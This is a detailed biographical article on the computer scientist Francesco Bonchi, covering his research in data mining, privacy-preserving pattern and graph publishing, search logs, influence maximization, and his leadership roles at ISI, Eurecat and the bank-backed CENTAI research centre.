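# Francesco Bonchi: Career and Research in Data Mining, Networks and Algorithmic Fairness

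## Education and early data mining research in Pisa

Francesco Bonchi is an Italian computer scientist who works on data mining, networks and the social effects of algorithms. He co-founded CENTAI, an artificial intelligence research centre in Turin, and directs its research, according to a biography from the Italian government's Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria. Searches for him often turn up Filippo Bonchi, an associate professor at the University of Pisa who works on logic and theoretical computer science.

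Data mining, also called knowledge discovery in databases (KDD), uses algorithms to find useful regularities in large collections of data. The textbook example is a supermarket, where each till receipt is a record and each product on it is an item. The support of a combination of items is the number of records that contain it, and a frequent pattern is a combination whose support reaches a chosen minimum. If 400 out of 10,000 receipts include both pasta and tinned tomatoes, and the minimum support is 300, then {pasta, tomatoes} is frequent. If 1,000 receipts include pasta, then 40% of pasta buyers also bought tomatoes, which may help the shop decide where to put its shelves. A shop with only 100 products has more than 10^30 possible combinations, so no program can count them one by one.

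A graph, or network, is a set of nodes, such as people, joined by edges, such as friendships. Unlike receipts, which record each customer separately, a graph records who has a tie to whom. Bonchi worked on patterns first, and most of the later work is about graphs. The two subjects overlap because a pattern can itself be a small graph that recurs inside larger ones. According to the bibliography dblp, Bonchi wrote about such patterns with Michele Berlingerio and Fosca Giannotti in 2007.

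### The Pisa KDD Lab

Bonchi began his research at the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab) in Pisa, a joint group of the University of Pisa's computer science department and ISTI, an institute of Italy's National Research Council (CNR). The Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, in an introduction to an interview with Giannotti, the lab's director, dates its founding to 1994 and counts it among the first research centres for data mining. Giannotti came from the CNR and Dino Pedreschi from the university. Bonchi published regularly with both from 1999 to 2008.

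Sapienza University of Rome, where Bonchi has sat on the board of a doctoral programme, describes him as active in data science research since 1998. He received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Pisa in 2003, according to an author biography on AbeBooks. His papers from around that year deal mostly with finding frequent patterns that also satisfy conditions set by the analyst. He then held a postdoctoral post at ISTI-CNR. The KDD Lab lists the post without dates, but his work with the group in the years just after his doctorate gives ISTI as his affiliation, and he was at Yahoo Research in Barcelona by 2009, so the post falls between the two.

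### Planning tax audits

Bonchi's first three publications, all from 1999, deal with fraud detection. The best known is *A classification-based methodology for planning auditing strategies in fraud detection*, a paper at KDD, the leading data mining conference. In it, Bonchi, Giannotti and colleagues (1999) asked how a tax authority should choose whom to audit. The authority wants to recover as much evaded tax as it can while spending as little money and staff time as possible.

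The laboratory worked on this question with the Ministry of Finance in 1998 and 1999. Nanni (2006), in the laboratory's teaching material *Data Mining per la Business Intelligence*, describes a file of 80,643 medium-sized and large companies with 175 attributes each. The team had combined data from tax returns with other sources, such as electricity and telephone bills and social security contributions for employees. The tax authority had already audited 4,103 of the companies. For those, the data also included the amount of evaded tax the auditors had established, with zero where they found no fraud.

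The team built decision trees from data on the audited companies. A decision tree labels a case through a series of questions, such as whether the declared profit is below one figure or the electricity consumption is above another. An algorithm chooses the questions using past cases with known outcomes. According to Nanni, the tax authority would accept only models produced by a clear, deterministic analysis that others could repeat on similar data. A tree meets that demand fairly well, since an official can follow its questions to the label.

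The cost of an audit entered before any learning took place. As the University of Pisa's course slides on fraud detection set out, the team estimated an audit cost for each company from its other attributes and subtracted it from the tax recovered:

actual recovery = recovery − audit cost

A company was labelled positive if the result was above zero and negative otherwise. The tree therefore learned to identify profitable audits rather than dishonest companies. A company that had evaded a small amount was labelled negative because auditing it would have lost money.

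The team then compared its trees with 366 audits that the authority had carried out. It had designed one tree to limit false positives (audits that would not pay for themselves) and the other to limit false negatives (profitable audits missed).

| Selection | Audits | Of these, unprofitable | Net recovery (million euros) | Net recovery per audit (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authority's own audits | 366 | about 250 | 159.6 | 0.44 |
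| Tree with few false positives | 59 | 11 | 141.7 | 2.40 |
| Tree with few false negatives | 188 | 98 | 165.2 | 0.88 |

The first tree would have brought in 89% of the money with 16% of the audits. The second would have needed only about half the audits to bring in more than the authority did, because it skipped many that cost more than they recovered. The figure of about 250 unprofitable audits in the first row follows from the two trees' error rates, 22% and 34%, which both imply that only about a third of the real audits paid for themselves.

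These large gains apply only to companies that the authority's experts had chosen to audit, so the trees were trained and evaluated on cases that already looked suspicious. The comparison cannot show how they would have done among the roughly 76,500 companies that nobody had audited. Economists now call this the selective labels problem. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, developed a method to deal with it using Italian data on sole proprietors, and still found substantial room to raise revenue by choosing audits with machine learning. Giannotti and Pedreschi also continued to work on tax fraud detection. Basta, Giannotti and colleagues (2009), in *High Quality True-Positive Prediction for Fiscal Fraud Detection*, worked with the Italian Revenue Agency on fraudulent claims for VAT credits.

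The second half of the 1999 paper mattered more for Bonchi's next work. Bonchi and colleagues found that existing software could not support the whole process, from preparing the data to judging the result. They argued for a logic-based database language with data mining built in.

### ExAnte

With such a language, an analyst could ask for all product combinations that sell together at least 50 times and cost at least 100 euros in total, and let the system find a fast way to answer. Giannotti, Pedreschi, Bonchi and Alessio Mazzanti gave a query language of this kind as their main research objective in *ExAnte* (2005). Conditions like the minimum price matter because frequent pattern mining usually takes in too much data and returns too many patterns, which makes the computation slow and the interesting results hard to spot, as Bonchi, Giannotti and colleagues pointed out in *Preprocessing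 for Frequent Pattern Mining through Data Reduction*.

Some extra conditions also make the search faster because of how they behave when a pattern grows. Frequency is anti-monotone, meaning that if a set of items is frequent, so is every subset. For example, every receipt that contains pasta, tomatoes and cheese also contains pasta and tomatoes, so the smaller set is at least as frequent. Apriori, the standard algorithm of the 1990s, relies on this property. It starts with single items and builds larger sets, skipping any that contain a set it has already found to be infrequent.

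A minimum total price, by contrast, is monotone, meaning that if a set satisfies it, so does every larger set that contains it. Suppose the program throws out {a, b} for being too cheap, without counting how often it occurs. Had it counted, it might have found that {a, b} was infrequent and ruled out every larger set containing a and b. Skipping one count may therefore make many others necessary, so researchers had come to regard monotone conditions as hard to exploit and not very effective.

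Bonchi, Giannotti and colleagues, in *ExAnte*, which they presented at the European conference PKDD in 2003, got round the conflict by applying the price condition to the records instead of the patterns. If a whole receipt costs less than the minimum, no combination of items on it can reach the minimum, so the receipt is useless and can go. ExAnte runs before the actual mining, in a loop:

1. Drop every record that cannot meet the condition, here every record whose total price is too low.
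2. Count the items in the records that remain, and delete from them each item that has become infrequent.
3. Deleting items lowers the totals of some records, so go back to the first step. Stop when nothing changes.

For example, suppose the prices are a = 6, b = 5, c = 2 and d = 4, and the four records are {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {c, d} and {b, c, d}. A pattern must occur at least twice and cost at least 10.

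| Stage | Records, with total price | Support of a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {a,b} 11; {a,b,c} 13; {c,d} 6; {b,c,d} 11 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Drop {c,d}, which costs only 6 | {a,b} 11; {a,b,c} 13; {b,c,d} 11 | 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| Delete d, now infrequent | {a,b} 11; {a,b,c} 13; {b,c} 7 | 2, 3, 2, – |
| Drop {b,c}, which now costs only 7 | {a,b} 11; {a,b,c} 13 | 2, 2, 1, – |
| Delete c, now infrequent | {a,b} 11; {a,b} 11 | 2, 2, –, – |

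All four items were frequent at the start, so Apriori alone would have counted all six pairs. It would have found three frequent pairs, {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}, two of which fail the price test. After ExAnte, only two copies of {a, b} remain, so the answer is obvious. This reduction needed both conditions, because dropping the cheap record made d infrequent, and deleting d then made another record too cheap.

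The loop also preserves every pattern that satisfies both conditions. Any record containing such a pattern costs at least as much as the pattern, so the first step never drops that record. Each item in the pattern occurs at least as often as the whole pattern, so the second step never deletes that item. The pattern therefore keeps the exact support it had in the original data, which the analyst needs to work out rules like the 40% of pasta buyers above.

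In the largest test that Bonchi and colleagues reported, they ran ExAnte on 8,533,534 artificial records to find patterns of at least six items with a support of at least 7,000. Four rounds cut the data to 278,288 records, about 3% of the original, and the frequent items from 2,367 to 289, in 45.6 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time. They also used real receipts from an Italian supermarket chain, with a minimum price of 100,000 lire (about 52 euros) and a support of at least 40. Fifteen rounds cut the frequent items from 2,010 to 722 in a second and a half. This reduced the number of possible pairs from about two million to 260,000, and the number of larger combinations by much more.

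The practical gain is greatest for rare patterns. An analyst interested in unusually expensive baskets has to set the minimum support very low, and an ordinary search then generates an unmanageable number of candidates. With a condition on the range of prices, the group could search the supermarket's 186,824 receipts for patterns that occurred as few as five times.

ExAnte needs a condition with a monotone part, and some natural conditions are not monotone, such as a minimum average price, since adding a cheap item lowers the average. If the average is at least n, the most expensive item must cost at least n, so the group used this second condition, which is weaker but monotone. The timings compared Apriori with and without ExAnte. The group expected similar benefits for every other mining algorithm, which is plausible because the data shrink before any of them starts, but those experiments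 did not test it.

*Efficient breadth-first mining of frequent patterns with monotone constraints* (2005), again by Bonchi, Giannotti, Mazzanti and Pedreschi, extended the idea with ExAMiner, which repeats the reduction at every level of an Apriori-style search instead of only once at the beginning. The query language also got a working system, ConQueSt, a tool for exploring patterns under constraints. According to dblp, Bonchi, Giannotti and four other researchers presented it in 2006.

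### Privacy in patterns and location data

*k-Anonymous patterns* (Atzori, Bonchi and colleagues, 2005) showed that, contrary to a common belief, a support threshold does not guarantee privacy. Even if a hospital publishes only patterns that hold for at least 50 patients, those patterns can still expose individuals.

The flaw is that a reader can combine patterns. Suppose the hospital reports that 61 patients are over 80 and come from a certain village, and that 60 patients are over 80, come from that village and tested negative for a disease. Both numbers are well above 50. Subtract one from the other, and exactly one patient over 80 from the village did not test negative. The neighbours may well know who it is. Longer patterns allow the same trick with more terms. The number of people who have trait a but neither b nor c is

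supp(a) − supp(a,b) − supp(a,c) + supp(a,b,c)

and this can come to one or two even when all four published numbers are in the hundreds.

To define when this is dangerous, the group borrowed k-anonymity, a standard for publishing data tables that requires each person's record to be indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 others. Atzori and colleagues applied the requirement to patterns instead of records. A threat arises when someone can infer from the published patterns the existence of another pattern that fits fewer than k people. They gave a method for finding all such threats in a set of results, so the data's owner can publish the results with a proof that they are safe.

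Atzori, Bonchi and colleagues (2005), in *Blocking anonymity threats raised by frequent itemset mining*, proposed distorting the patterns that threatened anonymity and leaving the data unchanged. In the hospital example, publishing 60 instead of 61 would be enough to hide the lone patient. This makes some of the published numbers slightly false, which ExAnte was designed to avoid, but altering a few results is less drastic than blurring the whole database before mining. Atzori, Bonchi and Giannotti (2008) kept to the same approach in the group's full account, *Anonymity preserving pattern discovery*.

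Location data are harder to protect, because people's movements can identify them even without a name attached. Someone who leaves a particular house every morning and stops at a particular office is easy to recognise. Bonchi took up this problem with Osman Abul and Mirco Nanni in "Never Walk Alone" (2008). The paper relies on the fact that positioning devices are imprecise and locate a moving person only to within a margin of error. If two people stay within that margin of each other for a whole journey, their recorded paths cannot be told apart. The method therefore groups similar paths and shifts the points in each group until the paths are close enough together. As with the altered patterns, this anonymity makes the data less accurate, and the method has to shift a path unlike any other a long way or remove it from the data.

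Bonchi continued his research on privacy at Yahoo, where he turned to the anonymity of people in social networks. He also kept his ties to Pisa. He and Giannotti, who was at ISTI, supervised the doctorate that Berlingerio (2009) completed at the IMT institute in nearby Lucca, by which time Bonchi was in Barcelona.

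## Yahoo Research Barcelona: search logs, social influence and graph algorithms

Yahoo opened a research lab in Barcelona in 2006 under Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a web search specialist who led it until 2015, according to a speaker biography from the conference Data By the Bay. Bonchi moved there from Pisa around 2008. His biographies don't give the dates he worked there, but his first papers with the lab's researchers are from that year. He probably stayed for at least five years, since a paper from August 2012 still lists Yahoo as his affiliation and the company gave him an award in 2013.

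Shortly before September 2010, Bonchi was a senior research scientist in the lab's Social Mining Group, according to the bookseller Abbey's, which stocks a book on privacy that he edited with Elena Ferrari. He later became director of research and led the Web Mining Research group, according to an author biography at Alibris. Yahoo had data on people's behaviour that a university group could hardly collect itself, including data from its search engine logs and its photo-sharing site, Flickr.

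Bonchi has also filed 16 US patents. Eight have been granted according to Sapienza's biography, and nine according to the Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria's text, which is probably later because it covers his move to CENTAI. Both mention Yahoo's 2013 Master Inventor Award, which suggests that many of the patents come from his years there.

### Search logs

A search engine's log shows who typed which query and when, but people mix queries for different tasks. Someone planning a trip might type "flights to rome", then "juventus score", then "rome hotels". A simple rule, such as starting a new session after half an hour without a query, would group all three together. It would also separate the two trip queries if the person looked for a hotel the next day.

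In *The query-flow graph*, Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues (2008) turned the search log into a network in which each distinct query is a node. An edge runs from one query to another if people typed the second after the first, and its strength estimates how likely the two are to belong to the same task. The group pooled the queries of many users and based the estimate on the queries' wording and the time between them. Bonchi's coauthors were Paolo Boldi and Sebastiano Vigna of the University of Milan, and Carlos Castillo, Debora Donato and Aristides Gionis of Yahoo.

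A path through this graph is a series of searches a user might make, and the strengths of its edges show how likely that series is. Suppose "flights to rome" leads to "rome hotels" with probability 0.3, and "rome hotels" leads to "hotels near termini" with probability 0.2. The whole path then has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The group used the graph to sort a user's queries into tasks and to suggest queries. To make suggestions, a program can take many short random walks from the query the user has just typed, following strong edges more often than weak ones, and suggest the queries it reaches most often.

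Boldi, Bonchi, Castillo and Vigna then asked what people are doing when they change a query. Their paper *From "Dango" to "Japanese Cakes"* won the best paper award at the Web Intelligence conference in 2009. The title gives an example of someone moving from a specific query to a more general one, since a dango is a Japanese sweet. In the longer journal version, *Query reformulation mining*, Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues labelled the edges of two large query-flow graphs with the type of change and found that good suggestions depend on these labels. Their suggestions were as precise as those from methods that track which results people click, and often better, with the advantage that their method still works when nobody clicks on anything.

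Graphs built from search logs become outdated as people's interests change, and they contain few edges for rare queries. Bonchi returned to rare queries with Raffaele Perego, Fabrizio Silvestri and others in *Efficient query recommendations in the long tail via center-piece subgraphs* (2012).

### Learning influence from past actions

Influence maximization means choosing a few people to start a behaviour so that it spreads to as many others as possible. The usual motive is viral marketing. Bonchi explained in an article based on a 2011 keynote that a company can reach a very large part of a network at very little cost if it picks the right people.

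David Kempe and colleagues had given the problem its standard form, with two models of how behaviour spreads. In the independent cascade model, each person who acts gets one chance to prompt each friend to act, and succeeds with a probability assigned to that connection. In the linear threshold model, each friend has a weight, and a person acts once the combined weight of the friends who have already acted reaches a random threshold. In both models, finding the best group is NP-hard, meaning that no fast exact method is known. A greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the person who most increases the expected spread, reaches at least 63% of the best possible spread.

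All this requires a probability for every edge, and researchers mostly made these up, for example by setting them all to 0.01. At the WSDM conference in 2010, Bonchi, Laks Lakshmanan of the University of British Columbia and Lakshmanan's doctoral student Amit Goyal showed how to learn the probabilities from a log of past actions. In the simplest version, if Anna has rated 50 films and Bruno later rated 10 of the same ones, her influence on him is 10/50, or 0.2. They also found that influence fades with time and that some people are much easier to influence than others. The 2010 work and its sequel each became a chapter of Goyal's dissertation (2013).

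The follow-up paper, *A Data-Based Approach to Social Influence Maximization* (Goyal, Bonchi and Lakshmanan, 2011), first tested whether using made-up probabilities instead of learned ones changes which users the greedy algorithm chooses. The algorithm picked 50 people from a community of about 13,000 users on the film-rating site Flixster, using either learned probabilities or one of three common guesses. The groups based on guesses each shared at most six people with the group based on learned probabilities. In a similar Flickr community, they shared none. Random errors of up to 20% in the learned probabilities changed only six of the 50 choices, so the data did not have to be perfect.

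Estimating spread from learned probabilities still took thousands of simulations, and the probabilities could be badly wrong for people with short records. One Flixster user had rated a single film, which 20 friends then rated too. The learning method gave this user a probability of 1 on all 20 edges, which in data mining terms is a rule that always holds but has a support of one. The greedy algorithm therefore picked the user first and predicted a spread of about 500 people.

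#### The credit distribution model

Goyal and colleagues therefore dropped the edge probabilities and worked directly from the log. Whenever a user acts, their model divides the credit among the friends who did the same thing earlier. If two friends acted before, each gets half. Credit then flows back along the chain, because those friends may have been following others:

Γ(v,u) = Σ Γ(v,w) × γ(w,u)

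Here γ(w,u) is the direct credit that w gets for u's action, and Γ(v,u) is the total credit that v gets for it. The sum runs over all friends w who acted before u, and Γ(v,v) = 1.

Suppose Anna and Dario each rate a film without following anyone. Bruno, a friend of both, rates it next. Carla, who is friends with Anna and Bruno but not Dario, rates it last. For Carla's rating, Anna and Bruno get half the direct credit each. Half of Bruno's own rating goes back to Anna, so her total for Carla is

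1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Dario gets the other 0.25 through Bruno. The model also avoids counting credit twice when it scores a group. Anna has 0.75 and Bruno has 0.5, but together they get 1 because 0.25 of Anna's credit passed through Bruno.

To predict how far a group's influence spreads, the model averages the group's credit for each user over all of that user's actions, then adds up these averages across the network. If Carla has rated four films and Anna gets credit for only this one, Anna's average for Carla is 0.75 / 4, or about 0.19. This corrects the mistake with the one-film user, whose predicted spread under the new model was 1.08 people, hardly more than the user alone.

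The full version refines the equal split with the findings from 2010:

γ(w,u) = (infl(u) / n) × exp(−delay / τ)

Here n is the number of friends who acted before u, and infl(u) is the share of u's actions that came soon after a friend's. The delay is the time between w's action and u's, and τ is the average time that actions take to pass from w to u. A friend who acted exactly τ before u gets 37% of the credit that one who acted just before u would get.

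Choosing the best group is still NP-hard, but the greedy algorithm keeps its 63% guarantee. It also runs much faster, because the credits can be computed in a single pass through the log, without simulations.

Goyal and colleagues set aside a fifth of the films for testing. For each one, they used the models to predict how many people would eventually rate it, based on which users had rated it before any of their friends.

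| Model | Flixster films predicted to within 30 people | Time to choose 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Credit distribution | 67% | 3 minutes |
| Independent cascade, learned probabilities | 46% | 40 hours |
| Linear threshold, learned weights | 26% | 25 hours |

Credit distribution was also the most accurate model on Flickr, where the two older models ranked in the opposite order. Choosing 50 people with it took six minutes, while after 27 days the linear threshold model had selected 17 and the independent cascade model none. But it uses a lot of memory, about 46 gigabytes for the largest Flickr run, which had 13 million recorded actions. A smaller sample would usually be enough, since on Flixster one million actions produced as good a group as 6.5 million.

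Goyal and colleagues also compared how far the chosen groups would spread a behaviour, and those chosen with credit distribution came out far ahead. This is much weaker evidence than the prediction test, because the spread had to be estimated with credit distribution itself, as no log contains a film that exactly those 50 people were the first to rate. Those groups were chosen to score highest on that model, so they would naturally do well when it was used to compare them.

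The model can predict accurately even if the credit it assigns does not measure influence. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, which researchers call homophily, so two friends may rate the same film only because they have similar tastes. The model still gives credit to whoever rated it first. This hardly matters for forecasting how many people will rate a film, but it matters to a company deciding who gets free samples, because someone who acts early without influencing others will not bring in more customers.

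The paper ranks highest of the 16 papers by Bonchi in a citation ranking of database papers. *Two Evidential Data Based Models for Influence Maximization in Twitter* (2017) also starts from past data, and adds network structure and each user's popularity to the measure of influence.

### Hiding people in a social network

Research like this needs data from real social networks, and publishing that data is risky even with the names removed. An attacker who knows that someone has exactly 212 friends can look for a node with 212 edges. Bonchi had worked in Pisa on anonymity in patterns and location data. In 2011 he, Gionis and Tamir Tassa of the Open University in Israel studied the effect of randomly deleting and adding edges.

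Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues (2012), in *Injecting Uncertainty in Graphs for Identity Obfuscation*, proposed hiding people's identities in a published social network by making its friendships uncertain. The data owner publishes a real friendship with a probability, such as 0.7, instead of deleting it, and can give a nonexistent friendship a probability such as 0.1. Many small changes like these can hide identities as effectively as a few full deletions or additions, and they distort the network less.

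Their example has four people. Person 1 knows everyone, persons 3 and 4 know each other, and person 2 knows only person 1. The published version looks like this:

| Pair | Truth | Published probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | friends | 0.7 |
| 1 and 3 | friends | 0.9 |
| 1 and 4 | friends | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | not friends | 0.8 |
| 2 and 4 | not friends | 0.1 |
| 3 and 4 | friends | 0 |

Suppose an attacker is looking for person 2 and knows only that the target has one friend. The attacker can use the published probabilities to calculate how likely each node is to be the target: 51% for node 4, 24% for node 2, 18% for node 3 and 6% for node 1. The best guess, node 4, is wrong. An attacker looking for someone with three friends does much better, because node 1 has a 90% probability of being the target.

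Boldi and colleagues measured the protection with entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is higher the more evenly the probabilities are spread. They required an entropy of at least log₂ k, its value when k nodes are equally likely. For k = 3 the minimum is 1.58, so the search for someone with one friend passes at 1.69 and the search for someone with three friends fails at 0.47. The definition allows a small share of people, ε, to stay unprotected. Boldi and colleagues argued that there is little hope of hiding Barack Obama's Twitter account and little need to hide it.

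Their algorithm looks for the smallest amount of noise that meets the requirement. It adds more noise to the edges of people with an unusual number of friends, because people with a more common number are already hard to tell apart. It also gives a few edges a completely random probability. Otherwise, an attacker could recover most of the network by treating every edge with a probability above 0.5 as a real friendship.

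They tested the method on three real networks, leaving at most one person in 10,000 unprotected. The errors below are averages over ten standard measurements, such as the number of edges and the typical distance between two people.

| Network | People | Error at k = 20 | Error at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors in dblp | 226,413 | 4.9% | 70.5% |
| Flickr | 588,166 | 11.2% | 41.5% |
| Yahoo! 360, a social network | 1,226,311 | 2.6% | 2.3% |

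At k = 20 the data remain fairly accurate. At k = 100 the results depend on the network, and the dblp version is not very useful for many purposes. In that version, the largest number of co-authors rises from 238 to 975, and the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two of a person's contacts also know each other, falls from 0.38 to 0.16.

The advantage over the 2011 methods also varies. The error was 5% against 92% for deleting edges at random with the same protection in the most favourable comparison, and 4.3% against 7.1% in the closest. The tests all assume an attacker who knows only how many friends the target has. An attacker who also knows how many friends those friends have could do better. Boldi and colleagues also left open the case where a company publishes the same network several times, which could let an attacker follow how a person's number of friends grows.

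### Graph algorithms

Bonchi shared two student paper prizes at the CIKM conference in 2009. One was for a paper with Michalis Potamias, Castillo and Gionis on finding the distance between two people in a very large network, which takes too long to compute from scratch for every search. They instead computed the distances from everyone to a few landmarks in advance. If one person is two steps from a landmark and another is three, the two are between one and five steps apart, and using several well-chosen landmarks narrows the range. The other prize was for a paper in which Bonchi, Matthijs van Leeuwen and two colleagues used the tags people attach to their photos to find groups of related pictures.

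In much of his later work on graphs, Bonchi looks for groups of nodes that belong together. *Correlation Clustering* (2022), a book with David García-Soriano and Francesco Gullo, covers the problem of grouping objects when each pair has been judged similar or dissimilar. The groups should contradict as few of these judgements as possible, and their number is not fixed in advance. If A is similar to B and B to C, but A is not similar to C, every grouping contradicts at least one judgement. Judging every pair can take a lot of work, since 10,000 objects form about 50 million pairs, so Bonchi and García-Soriano also worked on clustering with a limited number of judgements. dblp lists their paper on this under 2020, and a 2024 paper with Yuko Kuroki and others in which some of the judgements may be wrong. Also in 2024, Bonchi published a survey with Tommaso Lanciano, Atsushi Miyauchi and Adriano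 Fazzone on the densest subgraph problem, which is to find the set of nodes with the most edges per node. Four people who all know each other have six ties, or 1.5 each. Adding a fifth person who knows only one of them lowers the figure to 1.4, so the densest group leaves that person out. In 2020, Bonchi, Lanciano and Gionis had applied a related idea to brain scans, looking for sets of brain regions with dense connections in one group of people and sparse connections in another.

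## Research leadership in Turin and Barcelona, and service to the field

After leaving Yahoo, where he had been a director of research, Bonchi worked at the ISI Foundation and then at CENTAI, both in Turin, while also holding a part-time post at Eurecat in Barcelona.

### The ISI Foundation and Eurecat

ISI is a private nonprofit research centre that opened in 1983 with support from the CRT Foundation, a Turin grant-making body that ISI describes as its partner and funder. ISI's researchers use methods from physics, mathematics and computer science to study large social and technical systems, with a particular interest in health and sustainability.

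Bonchi started as deputy director, responsible for industrial research, and later became scientific director. Alibris's author biography lists the deputy post without dates. The list of papers on his ISI profile starts in 2016, so he had probably joined by then. As scientific director, he also coordinated the research area "Learning and Algorithms for Data Analytics".

Bonchi's ISI papers cover more fields than his Yahoo papers. With Ciro Cattuto and others, he studied how tightly connected groups in changing contact networks affect the spread of an epidemic. In a 2021 paper, he looked for causal relationships among the factors that drive share prices. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he co-authored a paper with 39 other researchers, including Giannotti, Pedreschi and Nanni from his Pisa years. They argued that giving citizens more data, and more control over it, would help contain the disease.

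Sources disagree about whether Bonchi is still ISI's scientific director. His ISI profile and Sapienza's biography both have the heading "Scientific Director", although the Sapienza page gives a CENTAI e-mail address. But the biography held by the Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria describes the ISI post as a former one, and it dates from before September 2023, because it mentions a conference that month as upcoming. An April 2025 copy of the ISI Foundation's staff list names Cattuto as scientific director and doesn't include Bonchi. The ISI profile is therefore almost certainly out of date, and Bonchi most likely left around the time CENTAI opened in 2022.

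Much of his group seems to have left too. Corrado Monti, Gianmarco De Francisci Morales and André Panisson co-wrote many of the papers on his ISI profile. None is on the 2025 staff list, but all three published with him again in 2024. He still has older ties to ISI through Giannotti, who sits on its scientific advisory board, and Gionis, a co-author since the Yahoo years, who is one of its fellows.

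Bonchi was part-time research director for big data and data science at Eurecat, the technology centre of Catalonia. The post kept him connected to Barcelona after his main job moved to Turin. The Dipartimento's biography still lists the post as current, alongside his work at CENTAI, but it is unclear whether he has kept it since 2023.

### CENTAI

The bank Intesa Sanpaolo announced CENTAI on 14 June 2022, with offices in its Turin skyscraper. CENTAI is a joint-stock company in which the bank has 49% and the researchers control 51%, according to Intesa Sanpaolo's *Introducing CENTAI, Advanced Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence Based in Turin* (2022). The researchers hold their share through another company, Sound of Mind, and Bonchi's biography from the Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria names him as that company's chief executive. He held this position while also directing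 CENTAI's research and sitting on its board.

When it opened, CENTAI had about fifty researchers and a board of seven. Three board members were senior executives of the bank, responsible for its governance, its Italian branch network and its technology. The other four were Bonchi, the chairman Marco Ciurcina, Filippo Raiteri, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who writes on the ethics of technology. The physicist Mario Rasetti chaired the scientific committee. The ownership, board and number of staff may have changed by 2026.

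Intesa Sanpaolo gave the centre commercial and scientific tasks. It was to develop data analysis methods for the bank, especially its new digital arm, Isybank, and to work for outside companies. Rasetti spoke of basic research into the foundations of AI and the causes behind events, which ordinary machine learning often misses because it looks for correlations. Bonchi was already studying causality at ISI and has continued to publish on it with Gabriele D'Acunto. Their work includes a 2024 paper on brain activity.

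Bonchi described the centre at a public presentation in Turin on 28 February 2023, which ItaliaOggi reported the next day (Capponi, 2023). He said that CENTAI was meant to combine advanced research with use in companies, on the model of a start-up. "We are a research institute, not a consultancy," he said, adding that the centre would try to add value by working on problems without going into the particulars of each business. It was already working on projects for the bank on synthetic data and financial crime.

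#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records with the same statistical properties as real ones. Bonchi told Capponi that they should have all the characteristics of real data and be indistinguishable from them. A bank cannot freely give its customers' transactions to researchers or software suppliers, but a program can learn the patterns in those transactions and generate invented customers with similar ones for outsiders to test their methods on.

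Realistic data can still violate privacy, however. A program that copied the bank's records would produce perfectly realistic data and expose every customer. The difficult cases are unusual people, as in Bonchi's earlier research on anonymity. Suppose the only dentist in a small town receives 90,000 euros from abroad every month. If the program generates a very similar dentist, the neighbours may recognise the real one. But leaving out everyone unusual would make the data of little use for studying money laundering, because launderers are unusual too.

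#### Financial crime

The work on financial crime is carried out through the Anti Financial Crime Digital Hub, a consortium in Turin that uses AI against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. According to FIRSTonline, its founding shareholders were CENTAI, the University of Turin, the Politecnico di Torino and the bank's innovation company, and they hoped other banks would join. The rector of the Politecnico approved its statute on 14 June 2022, the day of the CENTAI announcement. The consortium is planned to last until the end of 2070, according to the board minutes of the Politecnico di Torino (2022).

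The selective labels problem from Bonchi's 1999 work on tax audits also arises here, since a program that learns from past investigations may miss kinds of laundering that nobody has looked for. His later work is relevant too, because if accounts are nodes and transfers are edges, a gang that moves money among its own accounts may show up as an unusually dense part of the graph.

#### The bank as owner and client

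A research centre that depends on one company may avoid subjects that could embarrass the company. If CENTAI's researchers found that a bank's credit model treated women unfairly, they would want to publish the result, but the bank might prefer to correct the model quietly. A bank can also influence research by choosing which projects to pay for and which data to share.

The ownership split protects the researchers from some of this. With 51% of the shares, they can normally win an ordinary shareholder vote, and in 2022 the bank's three directors could not outvote the other four. The holding company, Sound of Mind, makes this majority more secure because it votes all the researchers' shares together. If fifty researchers each owned about 1% of CENTAI directly, the bank would need the support of only one of them to pass 50%. CENTAI's researchers have more formal control than Bonchi's group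 had at Yahoo, where the company owned the whole lab.

But if the bank pays for most of the centre's work, it can put pressure on the centre by ordering less, even without a majority of the votes. Outside clients would reduce this dependence. The announcement mentioned such clients but gave no breakdown of income. A company's statute or an agreement between its shareholders can also give a minority owner a veto over important decisions. CENTAI has an ethics committee, but its chairman in 2023 was Benanti, who had joined the company's board at its founding, so he could hardly provide independent oversight.

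Bonchi's publications are some evidence that the researchers choose their own subjects. dblp lists 33 journal and conference publications by him from 2023 to 2025, and none of their titles mentions banks, fraud or money laundering. Most are about graphs, fairness, polarization and explaining algorithms' decisions. Some of this work is useful to lenders, such as the papers on how people can reverse an automated refusal, but it is equally useful to the applicants they reject. This evidence isn't conclusive, because work for the bank may be unpublished.

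#### The government's copy of his biography

The Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria, the Italian prime minister's department for information and publishing, holds a biography of Bonchi, but it is unclear why. One possible link is Benanti, who chaired a committee on AI at the department. In January 2024 he spoke about its work to the parliamentary committee that oversees public broadcasting, as recorded in Commissione parlamentare Vigilanza RAI's *Audizione del Presidente del Comitato per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2024). His committee was studying how AI affects journalists and publishers, and whether large online platforms should have the same responsibilities as publishers. Nobody at the hearing mentioned Bonchi, and the biography lists no government appointment.

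### Conferences and journals

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, so the people who run them have a lot of influence over the field. The program chair oversees how papers are selected, and the general chair is responsible for the whole event. Large conferences often have several of each.

Bonchi's early service was on privacy, the subject he was then researching in Pisa. He helped to organise PinKDD, a workshop on privacy and security in data mining, in 2007 and 2008. He then became a program chair of larger conferences, and later a general chair. The main roles, most of them from the Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria's biography, were these:

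| Year | Conference | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | ECML PKDD, the European machine learning and data mining conference | Program chair |
| 2016 | ICDM, the IEEE's data mining conference | Program chair |
| 2017 | ACM Hypertext | Program chair |
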